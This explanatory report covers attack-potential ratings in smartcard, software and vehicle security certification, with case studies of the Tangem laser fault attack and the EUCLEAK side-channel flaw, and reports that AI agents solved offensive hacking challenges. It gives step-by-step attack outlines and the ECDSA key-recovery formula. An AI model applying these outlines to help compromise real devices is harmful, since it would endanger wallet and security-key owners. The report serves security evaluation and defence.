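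This is evidence that practitioners expect disagreement, but it does not show how much there is. Several laboratories could measure it with little effort by independently rating the same 20 written attack descriptions. The most useful result would be how often their ratings fell in different bands, since differences within a band do not change the verdict.

Evaluators can agree on a rating and still be wrong about attackers. In *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, Ruiz Gualda (2009) contrasted laboratories, which have limited resources and varying expertise, with real attackers, whom he described as experts with unlimited resources. He thought laboratories did better with products in restricted places, where attackers have little access or inside information, but had difficulty competing with attackers when anyone could buy and study the product. He also questioned whether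 evaluators at the two lowest levels should be excused from knowing about attacks in conference papers, which any attacker can read.

### How the rating differs from a severity score

Most security teams are more familiar with scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which organisations use to rank flaws for repair. A high CVSS score means that a flaw is serious, whereas a high attack-potential score means that it is hard to exploit.

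CVSS also combines the ease of exploiting a flaw with the harm that would follow, while an attack-potential rating leaves out the harm. Malacario and colleagues explain that the Common Criteria in effect assumes the maximum impact every time. A flaw that reveals one patient's phone number can therefore get the same rating as one that reveals every patient's diagnosis, as long as both violate the security target.

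Even the part of CVSS about ease of attack works differently. In version 3.1, the formula is:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each term has a few fixed values. Attack vector, for example, is 0.85 for an attack over a network and 0.2 for one that needs physical contact. Attack complexity is 0.77 if low and 0.44 if high. A flaw that anyone can easily exploit over the internet, without an account or help from a user, scores 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9, the maximum. The formula has no term for the time or equipment an attack takes, so an attack that takes an expert two weeks and one that takes a team half a year with custom hardware may both count as "high complexity".

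Malacario and colleagues tested whether CVSS could nevertheless predict attack potential. Under the European scheme, certificate holders must assess new vulnerabilities that may affect their products, and more than 40,000 vulnerabilities were added to the public list in 2024. These already have CVSS scores, so converting the scores to attack-potential ratings automatically would save laboratories a great deal of work.

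The researchers tried two straight-line formulas for converting exploitability into an attack-potential level on 20 vulnerabilities. The first, the line that best fitted the data, could never predict a High rating because it gives only about 15 points even at an exploitability of zero. The second ran from 24 points at the lowest possible exploitability to 0 at the highest. Each formula gave the right level for 12 of the 20 vulnerabilities. The second rated four of the others too high and four too low.

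If the formula puts the level too low, an evaluator spends time on a vulnerability that turns out to be residual. If it puts the level too high, a weakness that ordinary attackers can exploit may stay in a certified product because nobody looked at it again. A laboratory might use a formula that is wrong for eight vulnerabilities out of 20 to decide which to examine first, but should not use it to decide which to leave unexamined.

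## How the rating changes for smartcards, remote software and vehicles

Smartcard evaluators still score the discovery of an attack separately from its repetition, which the general method no longer does. The difference matters because a laboratory may spend months finding an attack on a bank card that thieves can then easily repeat on millions of identical cards. Other industries have also adapted the method, each assuming a different attacker.

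### Two scores for one attack

*Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out a separate points table for smartcard laboratories in the EU scheme. It divides each attack into two phases. Identification means creating the attack and showing that it works, including building any equipment. Exploitation means repeating the attack on another copy of the product. ENISA assumes that a different attacker carries out the exploitation, using step-by-step instructions from the first attacker. Evaluators score both phases and add the results.

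| Factor | Points for identification / exploitation |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0/0; under a day 1/3; under a week 2/4; under a month 3/6; over a month 5/8; over four months 6/10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0/0; proficient 2/2; expert 5/4; multiple experts 7/6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0/0; restricted 2/2; sensitive 4/3; critical 6/5; known to only a few individuals 9/not practical |
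| Access | Under 10 copies 0/0; under 30 copies 1/2; under 100 copies 2/4; over 100 copies 3/6 |
| Equipment | None 0/0; standard 1/2; specialised 3/4; bespoke 5/6; multiple bespoke 7/8 |
| Open samples | Public or not needed 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9 (identification only) |

The access rating depends only on the number of cards, because ENISA assumes that attackers can buy cards and study them for as long as they like. The same amount of time adds more points in the exploitation phase, which makes sense because a thief with many stolen cards must spend that time on each one.

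| Total points | Strongest attacker the product resists | Highest level it can meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | None | None |
| 16–20 | Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 or more | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

The names in this table describe the attacker the product resists, unlike those in the general table. The totals are also not comparable, since a score of 25 is enough for AVA_VAN.5 in the general method but not for smartcards.

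An expert extracted the office-door controller's secret key in three weeks. If the smartcard table applied to the controller, identification would score 13, with 3 for time, 5 for expertise, 2 for the restricted manual and 3 for the power-analysis tool. A proficient person with the instructions and the same tool could repeat the attack in an afternoon, so exploitation would score 9, with 3 for time, 2 for expertise and 4 for the tool. The total would be 22, so the controller would meet AVA_VAN.3, as it did under the general method.

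Now suppose every controller has the same key. The instructions can include it, so exploitation scores zero. The total falls to 13 and the controller fails at every level. The general method would still give 18 points and a pass at AVA_VAN.3, because extracting the key for the first time is still as hard.

Adding the two scores can still hide important differences between attacks. Suppose one attack takes an expert more than a month, sensitive design information, specialised equipment and over 100 cards, but reveals a key that all the cards share. It scores 20 for identification and 0 for exploitation. Another scores 11 for identification and 9 for exploitation because thieves need skill and equipment for every card. Both total 20, but the first is much worse for the card issuer once somebody publishes the key. An issuer should therefore ask for the two scores separately.

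ENISA acknowledges that its assumption about sharing is a worst case. Rival criminal gangs may keep a profitable attack to themselves, so the next gang has to discover it independently. But the assumption is sensible for evaluations, because a manufacturer cannot stop anyone from publishing the instructions.

### Test devices that attackers cannot buy

ENISA expects testing a new chip to take about three person-months, which is too short for some attacks on the finished product. For example, a card may disable itself when it detects a laser, so evaluators could destroy many cards while searching for a weak spot. The developer can lend them open samples, which run test software of the evaluators' choice without some of the usual protections. Evaluators can scan these for weak spots before attacking the real card. They can also use samples with known secrets, such as a key they chose, to check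 whether an attack recovers the right key.

Criminals would have to steal these special samples or find someone willing to supply them. Evaluators therefore score the attack twice, once as they carried it out, with points added for the sample, and once as an attacker would have to do it without the sample. The lower total normally counts. If an attack scores 33 without an open sample and 29 with one, the 29 counts and the card fails at AVA_VAN.5.

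As an exception, when an attack would be impractical without the sample, evaluators disregard the version with the sample if such samples are not public and the developer formally states that users cannot reach the same function on ordinary cards. The exception relies heavily on the developer being right. A similar product on sale with fewer protections might be just as useful to attackers, so ENISA also requires the developer to analyse that threat.

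### A laser attack on the Tangem card

Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* describes an attack with a large gap between the two phases. Tangem sells cards that store the keys to their owners' cryptocurrency. Ledger Donjon is the research team of Ledger, which sells competing wallets and so has a commercial reason to publicise flaws in Tangem's product. The team reported this flaw to Tangem in February 2026.

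An owner who forgets the password can normally reset it with two linked cards. The researchers wanted to reset it with only one:

1. They cut open a card, exposed the chip and wired it to a test board.
2. They recorded the chip's electromagnetic signals during a genuine reset and during a refused one. The point where the recordings diverged showed roughly when the card checks whether a reset is allowed.
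3. They fired a laser at different parts of the chip. The chip seemed to record each disturbance in permanent memory, and cards stopped working after about 256 of these events. The researchers learned to cut the power as soon as such a recording began.
4. They found a spot where one pulse made the card accept a new password without the old one.

The first attack took what Ledger Donjon calls an extensive period and used a laboratory setup costing about $250,000. After that, each repetition took about two hours, and every attempt in the team's tests succeeded. Turning off password recovery did not prevent the attack, and Tangem cannot update the cards' firmware. However, the attack requires physical possession of each card and leaves visible damage.

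Ledger Donjon does not rate the attack, so the scores below are unofficial estimates. The duration of the first attack and the number of cards it used up are guesses.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over a month: 5 | About two hours: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Between 10 and 29 cards: 1 | One card: 0 |
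| Equipment | Laser and signal-measuring equipment: 4 | Laser equipment: 4 |
| Open samples | None: 0 | Not allowed |
| Total | 15 | 9 |

The $250,000 of equipment counts as specialised rather than bespoke, because ENISA generally reserves the bespoke category for single tools costing more than €200,000 and lists high-end laser workstations as specialised. Identification gets an extra point because it requires two similar sets of specialised equipment.

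On this estimate the attack scores 24, so the card resists attackers with enhanced-basic potential. Raising expertise by one level in both phases would give 28, and classing the equipment as bespoke would give 27. Making both changes would give 31, the minimum for resisting attackers with high potential.

The Samsung chip inside the card has an EAL6+ certificate, which a buyer could wrongly assume covers the whole wallet. The flaw was in Tangem's own firmware, which relied on a single check that the laser could disrupt. Ledger Donjon recommends repeating the check at several points, so that an attacker would have to disrupt all of them.

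In *PSA Certified™ Attack Methods* (2025), a guide for evaluating chips in connected devices, GlobalPlatform considers it unlikely that anyone could repeat a laser attack in less than a week, but Ledger Donjon could repeat this one in two hours. It has not published the exact spot on the chip where it aimed the laser, so a thief who had only read its article would have to redo part of the search.

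### Remote attacks on software

PSA Certified, the scheme that uses GlobalPlatform's guide, applies the smartcard points to products such as internet-connected sensors. Its evaluators assume that attackers can already run their own code in the ordinary part of the device, and give no points for that step. They rate only the attack on the protected part, which holds the keys.

In one of GlobalPlatform's examples, an expert disturbs the power supply so that the device skips a security check and loads altered software. Finding the right moment scores 11 points. If the attack reveals a key that all the devices share, a layman can then load altered software on any of them in under an hour, which brings the total to 13. Without a shared key, a proficient attacker has to disturb each device in turn, which brings the total to 20. The scheme's Level 2 covers attacks worth up to 15 points but excludes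 physical attacks in the exploitation phase, so evaluators at that level consider the shared-key attack but not the one that disturbs each device.

The smartcard table is harder to apply to phones and other complex devices. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, a presentation from May, argues that people use it where its designers never intended because there are few accepted alternatives. O'Donoghue chairs the industry body's group on attack methods and has several complaints:

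- The table is mainly about physical attacks, but people who make connected devices worry more about remote ones. The number of copies an attacker destroys is hardly relevant to an attack over the internet.
- It takes little account of attacks that combine several weaknesses.
- It was designed for cards that often share keys and rarely receive updates. Phones usually have individual keys and regular updates, so losing one phone's key may do little harm, but an easy way of extracting keys from many phones would be catastrophic.

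A software attack can score few points on ENISA's table even if it takes months of expert work. Suppose an expert works for five months with public information and an ordinary computer. Identification scores 6 + 5 + 1 = 12. If the result is a program that anyone can run within an hour, exploitation adds 2 points for standard equipment. The total is 14, which is below the lowest band. Evaluators could add 4 points by treating the expert's own software as bespoke equipment, but the total would still be only 18.

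A low score is reasonable if anyone can use the attack program, because the next attacker has very little work to do. It is less reasonable if the manufacturer can repair every phone within days. The exploitation score also covers attacking only one more copy of the product, so it does not show how many phones an attacker can reach.

O'Donoghue gives the example of an attack on the protected environment, a separate area for sensitive work, in phones with Qualcomm chips. The attacker starts with control of the phone's media service, which is allowed to communicate with this environment. The first vulnerability lets the attacker write data they partly control to a place they choose in the protected memory. They combine this with a second vulnerability to redirect an unused command, and use a third to run code inside a protected application. A fourth gives them control of the core of the protected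 environment.

Each of the four vulnerabilities scores only 6 to 8 points for identification. GlobalPlatform warns that adding these scores, which would give 24 to 32 points before exploitation, overstates the difficulty of a combined attack. The same expert can do all four steps with the same computer, and ENISA requires one rating for the whole path. If finding the path took between one and four months, identification would score 5 for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment, or 11. A ready-made program would again add 2 for exploitation, bringing the total to 13, which means no rating even though the attack depends on four separate flaws.

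That seems too low for such a demanding attack. According to O'Donoghue, successful remote attacks on these environments are rare, and most vulnerabilities in them are not exploitable. Finding four that can be combined takes more than four times the luck of finding one, but the table has no points for this.

O'Donoghue's group is working on a rating method for software that would separate general skill in software analysis from experience with the type of product. The method might also consider whether the attacker needs special privileges or needs the victim to open a file. The group lists AI agents as a new topic under attack time. These agents could reduce both the time and the human expertise needed to find a combination of flaws, so estimates based on human analysts may soon be too high.

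### Attack feasibility in vehicles

Vehicle manufacturers use attack potential to decide which risks to treat. *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434) defines risk as a combination of impact and attack feasibility. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), feasibility falls as attack potential rises, from high for attacks that take little effort to very low for attacks that take very high effort.

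*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) compares the standard's three example ways to rate feasibility. One adds up points for the same five factors as the general method. A total of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low and 25 or more very low. Analysts then combine the feasibility rating with the harm to road users to get a risk value from 1 to 5.

The other two ways are quicker but rate every physical attack very low. One is based only on how the attacker reaches the vehicle. The other uses the exploitability formula from CVSS, which gives any physical attack a score of at most about 0.91, and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. A key that anyone can read through an open service port therefore gets the same rating as one inside a well-protected chip.

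The points method can tell these cases apart, but its result depends heavily on which attacker the analyst has in mind. Breier and Hou rate an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a vehicle's computer accept altered software:

| Attacker | Points | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| The first to develop the attack, working on a spare unit | 27 | Very low |
| Someone repeating it on their own vehicle or a spare unit | 11 | High |
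| Someone repeating it in a workshop | 15 | Medium |
| A stranger who must remove and refit the part unnoticed | 21 | Low |

The attack and the computer are the same in every row. Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from time, which scores 17 for the first attacker and 1 for the follower. The vehicle table has fewer time steps than the general one, so an attack that takes five weeks scores 17 there instead of 7.

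ISO/SAE 21434 does not separate identifying an attack from exploiting it. Breier and Hou recommend rating the attacker who repeats an attack that someone else has worked out, because vehicles stay in use for well over a decade and attack methods spread. Among the attackers who could cause the harm, they would rate the one with the widest access. This may be the owner, who has unlimited time to defeat a speed limiter that protects other people. Where evidence is required, they would give a part no credit for resisting attack until that evidence exists. These rules are cautious, but a manufacturer that considers only strangers with a few minutes beside the car will underestimate many attacks.

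New research can also change a rating. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) simulates two attackers who feed false position data to a lane-keeping system. One has the confidential design data, and the other only records the vehicle's normal messages and builds a statistical model from them. The second attacker does comparable damage but needs 13 fewer attack-potential points, so the feasibility rating rises from low to high. The standard calculation also gives this attack the same risk value as four cruder ones, although the simulated intrusion detectors rarely detected it and usually detected the others.

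Vehicle manufacturers may soon tell suppliers in advance how hard an attack should be, and so how strong their protections have to be. *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025) describes this planned target, called "targeted attack feasibility". A manufacturer might ask for low feasibility or below. The document that defines the target, ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles* (2026), was still a draft in July.

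A target is useful only if somebody checks that the product meets it. Smartcard manufacturers pay accredited laboratories to do this, but Wooderson notes that such evaluations are slow, expensive and hard to extend to the many different parts of a vehicle. One proposal for vehicles would let a colleague with a different direct manager assess some components. That colleague may be competent but would be less independent than an outside laboratory.

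### Evaluation in a fixed time

Another way to control the cost is to decide in advance how long an evaluation will take. *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (EN 17640), a European standard from 2022, uses attack potential to plan the work. Designers of a certification scheme first choose the attacker that products must resist at each of the EU's three assurance levels, "basic", "substantial" and "high". They then select the evaluation tasks and set limits, such as the number of days each task may take. The standard requires penetration testing only at "high".

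A small manufacturer benefits from knowing roughly what the evaluation will cost, but real attackers can continue after the evaluators stop. Smartcard evaluators also have limited time, but they can estimate how long an unfinished attack would take and rate it on that basis if they have measurements to support the estimate.

EN 17640 is intended for all three assurance levels, but it warns that a fixed-time scheme probably cannot deal with attackers of moderate or high potential. To match the strongest attackers, evaluators would probably need detailed design documents, which many fixed-time schemes do not require. A "high" certificate could therefore mean that a product resists only enhanced-basic attackers, as it could under the EUCC.

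## How ratings have held up as attackers improved

Evaluators score an attack based on the tools and knowledge available at the time, but the certificate normally lasts five years, and people may use the product for longer. During that time, somebody may find an easier attack that the evaluators missed, or new tools may make a known attack easier. Public records of flaws in certified products give some idea of how often evaluators miss an easier attack. Tests of AI agents suggest that new tools could soon make known attacks easier against many products at once.

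### Known flaws in certified products

*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) compared all the certificates on the official Common Criteria site, 1,631 active and 3,725 archived, with the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of security flaws. The researchers' software downloaded each certificate's documents, extracted details such as the assurance level, and searched the database for the product. A match required exactly the same manufacturer name, the same main parts of the version number and a similar product name. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% of the matches were correct.

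The software linked 362 certificates, or about 7%, to 3,114 known vulnerabilities. The true share is probably higher, because the software found a matching database entry for only 684 certificates. Buffer overflows were the most common weakness, and the mix of weaknesses was much like that in open-source software.

About 41% of the vulnerabilities were public before the product received its certificate. Some of these may not be mistakes by evaluators, since the developer may have already fixed them in the certified copy, but this can't be determined from the public documents. In at least one case, the developer had not fixed them before certification, and issued an update three years later for three vulnerabilities that were already public when the product was certified. About 40% of the cases became public while the certificate was valid.

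Janovsky and colleagues then asked whether products that met stricter requirements had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities, measuring severity by CVSS score. They used rank correlation, in which 0 means no relationship and −1 means that stricter requirements always go with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
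|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.33 |
| Description of interfaces | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Range of items under the developer's version control | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Overall level (EAL) | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |

A higher AVA_VAN level was therefore associated with less severe vulnerabilities but hardly fewer of them. The researchers call the link with severity strong, which seems overstated, because a correlation of −0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the severity ranks.

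The figures do not show that stricter evaluation caused the difference. Developers usually choose requirements in packages such as EAL4, so the levels of different requirements rise together and their effects cannot be separated in the data. Version control had a slightly stronger link with severity than vulnerability analysis did. Careful developers may do well on every requirement, or simple products may both reach high levels more easily and have fewer places for a serious flaw. Either explanation is more likely than good record-keeping preventing serious flaws better than attacking the product does. The number of known vulnerabilities also depends on how many people look for them, and a popular operating system gets far more attention than an obscure data diode.

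The software also counted flaws in parts of a product that the evaluation did not cover. The certification report for one network camera accepted that attackers could not connect a device to the local network, so the evaluators probably never tested the network interface. A flaw in that interface would still matter to a buyer whose camera is attacked through it, but it would be weak evidence of how well the evaluators did their job.

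The biggest gap in the evidence concerns smartcards, the products for which the rating method is most developed. The researchers left them out of the correlations because the database contained only two vulnerabilities that matched certified smartcards. Smartcard manufacturers mostly report flaws through other channels, so the low number is not evidence that the cards are secure. Evidence about smartcards therefore has to come from individual cases.

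### EUCLEAK

In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab published *EUCLEAK*, which describes an attack on chips made by Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers of secure chips. The flaw had been in Infineon's cryptographic library for 14 years (Roche, 2024). In that time, the chips and the library went through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

The flaw affects ECDSA, a common method of signing digital messages. A chip signs with a private key, d, which never leaves it. For each signature it also picks a fresh random number, k. From k it calculates a number r, and then a number s:

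s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

Here h is a number derived from the message, and "mod N" means that only the remainder after division by a fixed number N counts. The signature consists of r and s, which anyone may see. But anyone who also learns k can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N

For example, let N = 23, r = 3, h = 4, s = 8 and k = 6. Then ks − h is 44. The inverse of 3 is 8, because 3 × 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. Multiplying 44 by 8 gives 352, which leaves a remainder of 7, so the private key is 7. Real keys are about 77 digits long, but the calculation is the same.

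To sign, the chip must calculate k⁻¹. Infineon's library did this with a version of Euclid's algorithm, a series of divisions, and the time each division took depended on the numbers involved. An antenna held close to the chip picks up its electromagnetic signals, which reveal those times. Infineon had tried to hide k by first multiplying it by a random number, but this number seems to have been only 32 bits long, so a computer could try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possibilities.

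Roche wanted to attack the YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug into a computer to prove who they are when they log in. Its owner cannot choose or read its private keys, which makes experiments difficult, so he bought a cheap programmable smartcard with a similar Infineon chip and loaded it with keys he knew. He looked for a leak in the longest part of the signing calculation and found nothing, but then noticed that a short step near the end did not always take the same time. He worked on and off for two years, and gave up "definitely" in the summer of 2023 before starting again the next year. In spring 2024 the attack worked on the smartcard and, two weeks later, on a YubiKey.

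A thief could use the attack as follows:

1. Steal the victim's password, for example with a fake login page.
2. Borrow the YubiKey and cut open its plastic case.
3. Hold the antenna over the chip for a few minutes while the device signs login requests.
4. Close the case and return the device before the victim notices.
5. Calculate the private key from the recordings. This took Roche about 24 hours, and he thinks that better software could do it in under one.

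The thief can then log in to that account without the device. Each account has its own key, so the thief has to make new recordings for each account. The basic equipment costs about €10,000. Roche used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but believes a cheaper one would have been enough.

### What the flaw does to the rating

Nobody has published an official rating of EUCLEAK. The estimate below uses ENISA's smartcard table and assumes two cases for the second attacker. In the fast case, a proficient person follows good instructions and finishes within a day. The slow case is based on *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025), which describes how specialists at the security company NCC Group repeated the attack in two weeks.

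| Factor | Identification | Exploitation, fast | Exploitation, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over four months: 6 | Under a day: 3 | Under a month: 6 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 | Expert: 4 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Under 10 copies: 0 | Under 10 copies: 0 | Under 10 copies: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
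| Open samples | Public: 0 | Not scored | Not scored |
| Total | 14 | 9 | 14 |

The attack scores 23 in the fast case and 28 in the slow one. AVA_VAN.5 requires 31, so a chip with this flaw should fail at that level in both cases. The programmable smartcard matters because anyone could buy one and use it in place of an open sample.

A product can fall short of its certificate because evaluators overrated the difficulty of a known attack, because they missed the attack, or because the attack later became easier. In the case of EUCLEAK, it seems most likely that evaluators missed the attack. The leak was there from the start, and the recordings that revealed it did not require exotic equipment. Outsiders can't rule out a wrong rating, because the evaluators' detailed reports are confidential. But Roche reports that the flaw "went unnoticed", and Infineon had little reason to leave a known weakness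 in place when a longer random number would fix it.

Changing knowledge may also have played a part. Roche believes nobody had previously shown this version of Euclid's algorithm to be vulnerable to such an attack. He quotes researchers who wrote in 2020 that, as far as they knew, it was considered safe. An evaluator in 2012 could have noticed the varying times and reasonably moved on to something that looked more promising.

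The 80 evaluations were weaker evidence than their number suggests. If each had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it is 0.95^80, or less than 2%. Either the chance was much lower than 5%, or the evaluations were far from independent. Both are plausible, because evaluators look for attacks they know about and laboratories can reuse parts of earlier evaluations. According to Janovsky and colleagues, a product usually goes back to the same laboratory for re-evaluation. They also see a conflict of interest, because the developer pays the laboratory.

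### One flaw, many certificates

Reuse also spreads a flaw from one certified product to others. A passport may contain a certified chip that runs a certified library, and its evaluators rely on the earlier certificates instead of testing everything again. Janovsky and colleagues traced the references between certificates and found that by late 2023 the average smartcard relied on nearly two other certified products.

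ROCA, another flaw in an Infineon library, shows the consequences. It made some RSA keys, a different kind of cryptographic key, much easier to break. The sec-certs software linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to them. Estonia's national identity cards were also vulnerable. An official warning went to all EU members in June 2017, but the Estonian government did not learn that its cards were affected until September, shortly before an election in which people could use them to vote online. The warning named two other products, which used the same library as the Estonian cards but a different chip.

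Certifiers had several months' notice of EUCLEAK, as Roche informed Infineon and the French and German authorities in April 2024. Infineon had a working repair by late July. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, BSI, the German cybersecurity agency that issued many of the certificates, then certified three Infineon computer security chips with updated software. BSI said that German identity cards were not vulnerable and that it was still analysing other products that used Infineon's chips and libraries. It said some of these could receive updates, while owners of others might have to manage the risk.

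YubiKeys belong to the second group. Yubico, the manufacturer, switched to its own library in May 2024, but nobody can update the devices it sold before then. Roche still advises people to keep using them, because fake login pages are a much more common danger than someone stealing the device and attacking it with an oscilloscope.

### People and agents on the same hacking challenges

EUCLEAK took a skilled researcher two years, with long breaks. AI agents may shorten such work. Two RAND studies suggest how quickly the situation has changed for ordinary software.

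The first study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), reports a randomised trial with 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned it. Half of the participants could use leading chatbots of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the others worked without AI. Everyone attempted challenges that required a complete attack, from exploring a network to exploiting a flaw. On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI, and most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Half of the people with AI had a chatbot refuse to answer.

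The second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs by itself. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, both available in April 2026. The researchers wrote simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge, and intervened only when a program got stuck. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, while people in the earlier trial had eight hours. The whole set cost less than $20.

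| | People with 2025 chatbots | AI agent, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | Solved all of them |
| Human skill | Novices and people with technical backgrounds | Enough to install and start the agent |

The second study used newer models and also let them act without a person typing each command, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed. One model also saved some time by using progress that a different model had left on a target system. Neither problem seems large enough to account for the result.

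The implications for certified products are less clear. The challenges were designed to be solvable and nobody was defending the systems, whereas a laboratory has usually removed the easy flaws from a certified product before an attacker gets to it. But the models tested were not the strongest even in April. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 and its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, on flaws in the Firefox browser, over several hundred attempts. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* reports that Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

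### Re-rating the door controller

The attack on the office-door controller scored 18 points because an expert needed three weeks, a confidential manual, an afternoon with the controller and a power-analysis tool. If an AI agent did the analysis, so that a layman could carry out the whole attack in a day, the manual, the access and the tool would still add 8 points.

| Version of the attack | Time | Expertise | Other factors | Total | Attack potential | Highest level the controller can meet |
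|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 6 | 8 | 18 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| One day instead of three weeks | 0 | 6 | 8 | 14 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| Layman instead of expert | 4 | 0 | 8 | 12 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| Both changes | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | Basic | None |

The controller is the same in every row, but with both changes it goes from passing at AVA_VAN.3 to failing at every level. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that a layman with an AI agent could carry out this attack. Somebody still has to connect the tool to the right part of the circuit, and RAND's challenges involved no physical work of this kind.

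Software has fewer other sources of points if attacks come to require less time and expertise. The evaluators recorded an error in the hospital program's code for reading scanned letters, but the program still passed at AVA_VAN.3 because an expert would need three months to exploit the error. Those 16 points come entirely from time and expertise. If an agent could produce the attack in a day for a layman with an ordinary computer, all 16 would disappear and the program would fail, even though the evaluators had overlooked nothing.

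Counting the agent as equipment would add no points if anyone can rent it for a few dollars, because readily available tools score zero. A model that its developer gives only to selected organisations could count as bespoke and score 7, but the hospital program would still be in the Basic band. Those 7 points might not last either, because in July ENISA (2026) reported an expectation that models anyone can download might match the best ones within 9 to 12 months.

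A developer could prepare by recalculating each score with no points for time or expertise. A product would then meet AVA_VAN.3 only if every successful attack scored at least 14 points on the other three factors, for example by requiring both sensitive design information and bespoke equipment. Few ordinary software products could pass this test. It would be too strict for certification today, but it would show which certificates depend most on human experts being slow and scarce.

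### What agencies and certifiers have done

CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions from cyberattacks, is mainly worried about how quickly attackers exploit vulnerabilities. It cites a Google estimate that in 2018 attackers began exploiting a vulnerability an average of 63 days after disclosure. The latest figure is minus seven days, meaning exploitation typically starts before a patch exists. Organisations often need 30 to 60 days to install patches. CERT-EU recommends fixing critical flaws in exposed systems within days and, where that is impossible, using other protections such as temporary limits on access.

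ENISA gives similar advice. It also no longer considers low-risk flaws harmless, because AI models can combine several of them into a working attack. This warning applies directly to residual vulnerabilities. Agents can try far more combinations than human evaluators, who can examine only a few promising ones. ENISA also wants common European tests for advanced AI models, including simulations of combined attacks. It publishes the attack-potential table for smartcards but proposes no changes to any of the tables.

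Certifiers have started to discuss such a change. At the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome in autumn 2026, the head of Italy's certification body led a panel on the subject. The panel's announcement, ICCC's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, listed the calculation of attack potential among the things AI is reshaping. Mirko Malacario, who had tried to predict attack potential from CVSS scores, also spoke there. In the summary of his talk, ICCC's *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), he expects certification to evolve rather than be replaced. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026) describes another project, which would adapt attack potential to products that use deep learning.

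This is slow compared with how quickly the tools improve. Certifiers have good reasons for caution, because a new table could change the results for thousands of products, and scores from different editions would not be comparable. Until certifiers agree on a new table, evaluators can still use the existing one honestly, because it already requires them to assume a fast attacker and the definition of elapsed time does not exclude attackers who use AI. But two laboratories could assume the attacker has different agents, so evaluators should state in each rating which tools they assumed and on what date.

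### Expiry, reassessment and patches

A certificate's expiry date doesn't reliably show how long its rating will hold. BSI (2025) certified an Infineon chip at EAL6, plus requirements for handling reported flaws, and the certificate is valid until June 2030. ENISA expects that downloadable AI models might catch up with the best ones within a year. If they do, this could happen several times before the certificate expires.

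Germany and the Netherlands check more often when one certified product is built on another, requiring a new evaluation of the oldest certificate every 18 months. Manufacturers also voluntarily submit updated versions for certification. For example, one chip in sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* received its first certificate in 2023, two more in 2024 and another in 2025.

Frequent checks help most when the threat is already known. A laboratory that re-evaluates the door controller can look up the current tools and recalculate the score. It is less likely to find a flaw that the previous evaluation missed, especially if it repeats the same tests. The type of chip in the YubiKey received five certificates between 2014 and 2022, and Roche lists the same vulnerable version of the library for all of them.

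A developer can make minor changes to a certified product through a shorter procedure called maintenance, but in the EU scheme the repair of an exploitable vulnerability needs another evaluation. Until that evaluation is finished, a customer may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate. The repaired version is usually safer, but a customer whose contract requires certified products may not be free to choose it.

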